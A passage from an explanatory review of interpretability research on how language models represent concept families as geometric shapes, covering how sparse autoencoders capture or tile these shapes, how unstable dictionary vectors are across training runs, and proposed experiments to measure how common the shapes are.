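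Engels and colleagues reasoned that an SAE should use many vectors to represent a ring. If only a few vectors spanned the ring's plane, most points would need at least two at once, which the penalty discourages. If a separate vector points at each member, one is enough. Many of these vectors will be similar because they share a plane. The researchers therefore grouped dictionary vectors by cosine similarity and rebuilt each activation from the vectors in one group, which removed everything else in the activation. They then plotted the rebuilt activations and tested whether these formed an irreducible feature.

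The definition starts from a feature f with several coordinates. Rotate and shift f so that its coordinates split into two sets, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift makes at least one of these statements true:

- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b).
- The distribution consists of two parts that don't overlap, and b = 0 throughout one of them.

A two-dimensional cloud of points is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes its coordinates independent or puts a sizeable part of it on a line. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. However we rotate the circle, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, so the coordinates are never independent. A straight line also meets a circle in at most two points, so no sizeable part of the distribution lies on a line. Points that follow a two-dimensional normal distribution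 are reducible, because we can always rotate them until their coordinates are independent.

Taken literally, the definition would also exclude seven exact points at the corners of a heptagon, since a line through two corners contains two sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues used two graded scores instead. The first is the mutual information between a and b, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other, minimized over all rotations. The second is the largest share of points within a thin band around any line. Irreducibility is thus a matter of degree, and the nearly empty gaps that Gupta and colleagues found between the days count slightly against calling the weekday ring irreducible.

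The search produced 1,000 clusters in GPT-2. The days of the week ranked 9th on a combination of the two scores, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The paper presented only these three as clearly interpretable shapes. One of its authors wrote in a comment on Mendel's forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) that the team had plotted only the 500 GPT-2 clusters whose vectors were most similar to one another. They also looked at about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B, where only the days and months seemed clearly interesting.

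Three in 500 and two in 2,000 are very low yields, but they count only what people recognised in flat plots of a few components. A tree of animals would probably look like scattered clusters in such a plot.

### Capturing a shape or tiling it

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* offers a different explanation for the low yield, which is that SAEs break shapes into pieces. It models an activation as a sum of points on several shapes:

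x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

In a sentence about a cold Monday in 1975, x might be the sum of a point on the temperature curve, a point on the weekday ring and a point on the curve of years, with no contribution from other families. If every shape were a straight ray from the origin, the model would be the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the sum as a working model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

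An SAE captures a shape if a small, fixed group of dictionary vectors rebuilds every point on it. The group should be no larger than the number of dimensions the shape spans, which is two for a ring. (Since amounts can't be negative, a ring centred on the origin actually needs at least three vectors.) Alternatively, the SAE can tile the shape with vectors that each cover only part of it. Tiling takes two forms. In shattering, the vectors divide the shape among themselves with little overlap. In dilution, several vectors cover each region, and many of them also cover neighbouring regions. An invented example for a ring of weekdays that lies to one side of the origin shows the difference:

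| Regime | Vectors used for the ring | Active on "Monday" | Which vectors are active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | Both | The same two for every day |
| Shattering | 7 | Only Monday's | None |
| Dilution | 20 | Four, some of them shared with Sunday or Tuesday | Some pairs often, others never |

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary captures a shape under ideal conditions. For a shape with k dimensions, the dictionary must contain exactly k vectors that together span the shape, and no two vectors in the whole dictionary may have a cosine similarity above 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a ring. Real dictionaries probably break the similarity limit, given that Engels and colleagues found their rings by looking for groups of similar vectors.

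The researchers first tested these ideas on artificial data with 48 known shapes, six of each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was a sum of points on four of the shapes, in 128 dimensions. They trained SAEs with 512 dictionary vectors, of which between 3 and 25 were active at once, then measured how well the best few vectors alone could rebuild each shape.

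Capture was best with about four active vectors. Unrelated shapes shared vectors when fewer were active, and the SAE moved into dilution when many more were. Four is surprisingly low, because four shapes spanning an average of 2.6 dimensions each should need ten or eleven vectors in total. Even the best setting may therefore fall well short of full capture.

The researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined nine families they had chosen by hand, including weekdays, ages, temperatures, colours and political bias. The reconstruction of each family kept improving as they added vectors, even when there were already many more vectors than dimensions in the family. Among the vectors for years, some were active every ten years, following the last digit, and others followed the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a vector labelled "Cold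 weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature family and one for extreme heat at the other. Someone reading these labels separately would have no reason to suspect that the vectors belong to a single curve. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are in the diluted regime.

### Grouping vectors by when they are active

To put the pieces back together without labels, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Set sᵢ to 1 when dictionary vector i is active and to −1 when it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

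exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ + Σ hᵢ·sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of vectors. The number hᵢ accounts for how often vector i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly i and j go together, or avoid each other, once the model has accounted for all the other vectors. Capture should give positive couplings within a family, shattering negative ones and dilution a mixture. The method groups vectors with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether each group's activity varies in only a few dimensions.

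A simple measure of joint activity would miss a shattered family, because the vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are never active on the same word. The vectors for "Monday" and "banana" are never active together either, so a lack of joint activity isn't enough to identify a family. The method probably relies on some shared vectors, such as one that is active for weekdays in general, to link the members.

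In Llama, the search recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups. It also found a family that nobody had named in advance, which seems to represent how much measurement error or imprecision a scientific text describes. Premise 7 depends on discoveries of this kind. But Bhalla and colleagues named the family after looking at it, and they didn't test its effect on the model's output. A stronger test would be to write new sentences that describe different amounts of measurement error, and predict their order along the shape before extracting their activations. The researchers also don't report how many groups they examined to find this one, so the result can't be used to estimate how common such families are.

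Bhalla and colleagues found that couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the families well, and that cosine similarity failed. This conflicts with the earlier search, where, according to a comment by a coauthor of the Engels paper, cosine similarity found the rings and a measure of joint activity found nothing interesting. The two teams used different models, SAEs and measures. Bhalla and colleagues also compared only nine vectors, three from each of three known families, so their result is weak evidence of which method would work best on a whole dictionary. They call grouping after training a workaround, and Goodfire says it is developing new architectures for the task.

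Other groups have already built autoencoders that look for shapes during training. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single dictionary vectors with small groups of them. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use quantities of the form

z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

With two perpendicular directions v and equal weights λ, z has the same value everywhere on a ring centred on the origin, so a single unit can respond to the whole ring. In a small Qwen 3.5 model, one such unit responded to years. Another placed uses of the word "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests of these units to future work.

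### Could the account of SAE failures be wrong?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that shapes also explain two known weaknesses of SAEs. First, SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn partly different dictionaries. They say this is because many sets of vectors can describe the same shape equally well, just as a map's grid works at any angle. Second, steering with a single dictionary vector is often weak or erratic. They say this is because the vector points at one patch of a curve, so adding more of it pushes the activation off the curve.

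Both explanations are plausible, but finding that an SAE is in the diluted regime does little to test them. Almost any pattern of couplings would count as capture, shattering or dilution, so the account needs predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a vector as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the vectors reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable vectors changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space each time.

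Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to confirm that this can happen for the reason Bhalla and colleagues give. They built the data from 100 known vectors in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the vectors lying in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but the SAE vectors for it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

However, the unstable vectors in GPT-2 don't look much like pieces of concept families. Removing them affected the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many because unstable vectors are active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable vectors mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones, and many unstable vectors responded to punctuation or fragments of words. A shared subspace can make a dictionary unstable, but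 these results don't show that families such as weekdays and years cause much of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence doesn't prove that every unstable vector arises this way.

Dooms and colleagues found a similar split with their own method. Across autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, agreement between individual units was only 15% to 50%, while agreement between the spaces they spanned was more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAE and found that individual vectors matched poorly, but that the SAEs' outputs on a given family had much the same arrangement. Any SAE that reconstructs activations well has to preserve their arrangement, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

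Known families would provide a direct test of this explanation. If Bhalla and colleagues are right, the dictionary vectors for weekdays should change more between runs than vectors for isolated concepts that are active equally often, while the plane of the ring stays the same. If the weekday vectors are just as stable, the explanation fails for that family.

If this account of steering is right, a single vector should work nearly as well as the whole group on a family that lies along an almost straight line, and much worse than the group on a tightly curved one. If the gap between vector and group were the same for both families, curvature would not be the cause. The MAxBench results, where subspaces beat SAEs, don't settle this because much of the subspaces' advantage came from their offset, which has nothing to do with curvature.

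### The arrangement of whole dictionaries

Researchers can study how all the vectors in a dictionary lie relative to one another, instead of looking for one family at a time. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) does this for Gemma 2 2B at three scales.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one formed by man, woman, king and queen. Their first search of the dictionary found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activations for word pairs with known relations, such as countries and capitals, and found that differences in word length were hiding the pattern. "Switzerland", for example, is much longer than "Bern". The parallelograms became much clearer after they removed such distractions, but to do this they had to specify which pairs shared a relation, so the method cannot discover relations that nobody has named.

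At a larger scale, they grouped about 16,000 dictionary vectors by how often they were active in the same 256-token stretch of text. Vectors that were active together also tended to lie close together in activation space. One region was active mainly on code and mathematics, and the rest mainly on English prose. Agreement between the groups based on activity and those based on position was 954 standard deviations above chance. The arrangement is therefore not random, but the agreement could still be weak, because with 16,000 vectors even a weak pattern can be very far from chance. The analysis covers the whole dictionary but reveals only broad topics, not exact relations like those among the seven words in the weekday ring.

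At the largest scale, the variance of the dictionary vectors was concentrated in relatively few directions, most strongly in the middle layers. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why any of this structure forms.

Mendel argues that the superposition hypothesis can't explain how the vectors are arranged. If overlap were only a side effect of limited space, it shouldn't matter which vector lies near which. Suppose someone had a perfect description of every dictionary vector and when it is active, and used it to build a copy of the activation space with the vectors pointing in random, nearly perpendicular directions. The copy would contain the same concepts, but the weekdays would no longer be in order. Mendel considers three ways to explain the arrangement: a separate explanation for each shape, a theory of arrangement added to superposition, or a new theory that replaces superposition.

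Adding the correlations between vectors to the description would not save the hypothesis, because it would only restate what needs explaining. As a commenter pointed out, the correlations between all pairs determine the whole arrangement except for an overall rotation. A later reviewer agreed with the post's main point and knew of no improved theory.

Work by Karkada and colleagues on word statistics and by Prieto and colleagues on helpful overlap provides part of such a theory, but it doesn't yet explain a full SAE dictionary from a large model.

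Mendel also worried that researchers had noticed rings because earlier work on clock arithmetic had taught them to look for them. A commenter replied that a circle is essentially the only nontrivial way to represent clock arithmetic, so it would keep turning up whether or not anyone was looking. But Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers, which weakens this reply. Rings may be common for other reasons, and other shapes may be common too but harder to recognise.

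### What share of a model the known families explain

Nobody has measured what share of a language model's activations or behaviour the known families explain.

The available figures measure only related quantities. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues analysed account for more than 85% of the variance in Llama's activations, but they use tens of thousands of vectors, few of which anyone has assigned to a family. Dooms and colleagues come closest to measuring how common shapes are. In one layer of their Qwen model, five dimensions were enough to describe most units well. Many units were nearly one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated ones. But a unit with several dimensions doesn't necessarily represent a concept family. For example, one of these units separates uses of the word "said" by context.

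Park and colleagues studied WordNet categories, which are the closest thing to a broad sample of families, but they tested only the last step of the model's computation.

A researcher could estimate the families' share of behaviour by removing them. Let L be the model's average loss on ordinary text at predicting the next token. Replace the contents of every known family's subspace with its average and call the new loss L_families. Then replace the whole activation with its average and call that loss L_all. The share is

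(L_families − L) / (L_all − L)

A family's subspace also contains other information because of superposition, so the experiment would need a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions with similar variance. The result would also depend on the text, since weekdays might matter very little across the whole internet but a great deal in a collection of appointment emails.

To estimate how common clear shapes are, researchers could draw families at random, for instance from an encyclopedia's categories, and write down the expected relations before extracting any vectors. They could then report the fraction of all the sampled families whose arrangement in the model matches those relations better than their arrangement in static word embeddings does. If only a few families passed, the ring of weekdays would still be real, but a method that infers a model's knowledge from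 such shapes would miss most of that knowledge.
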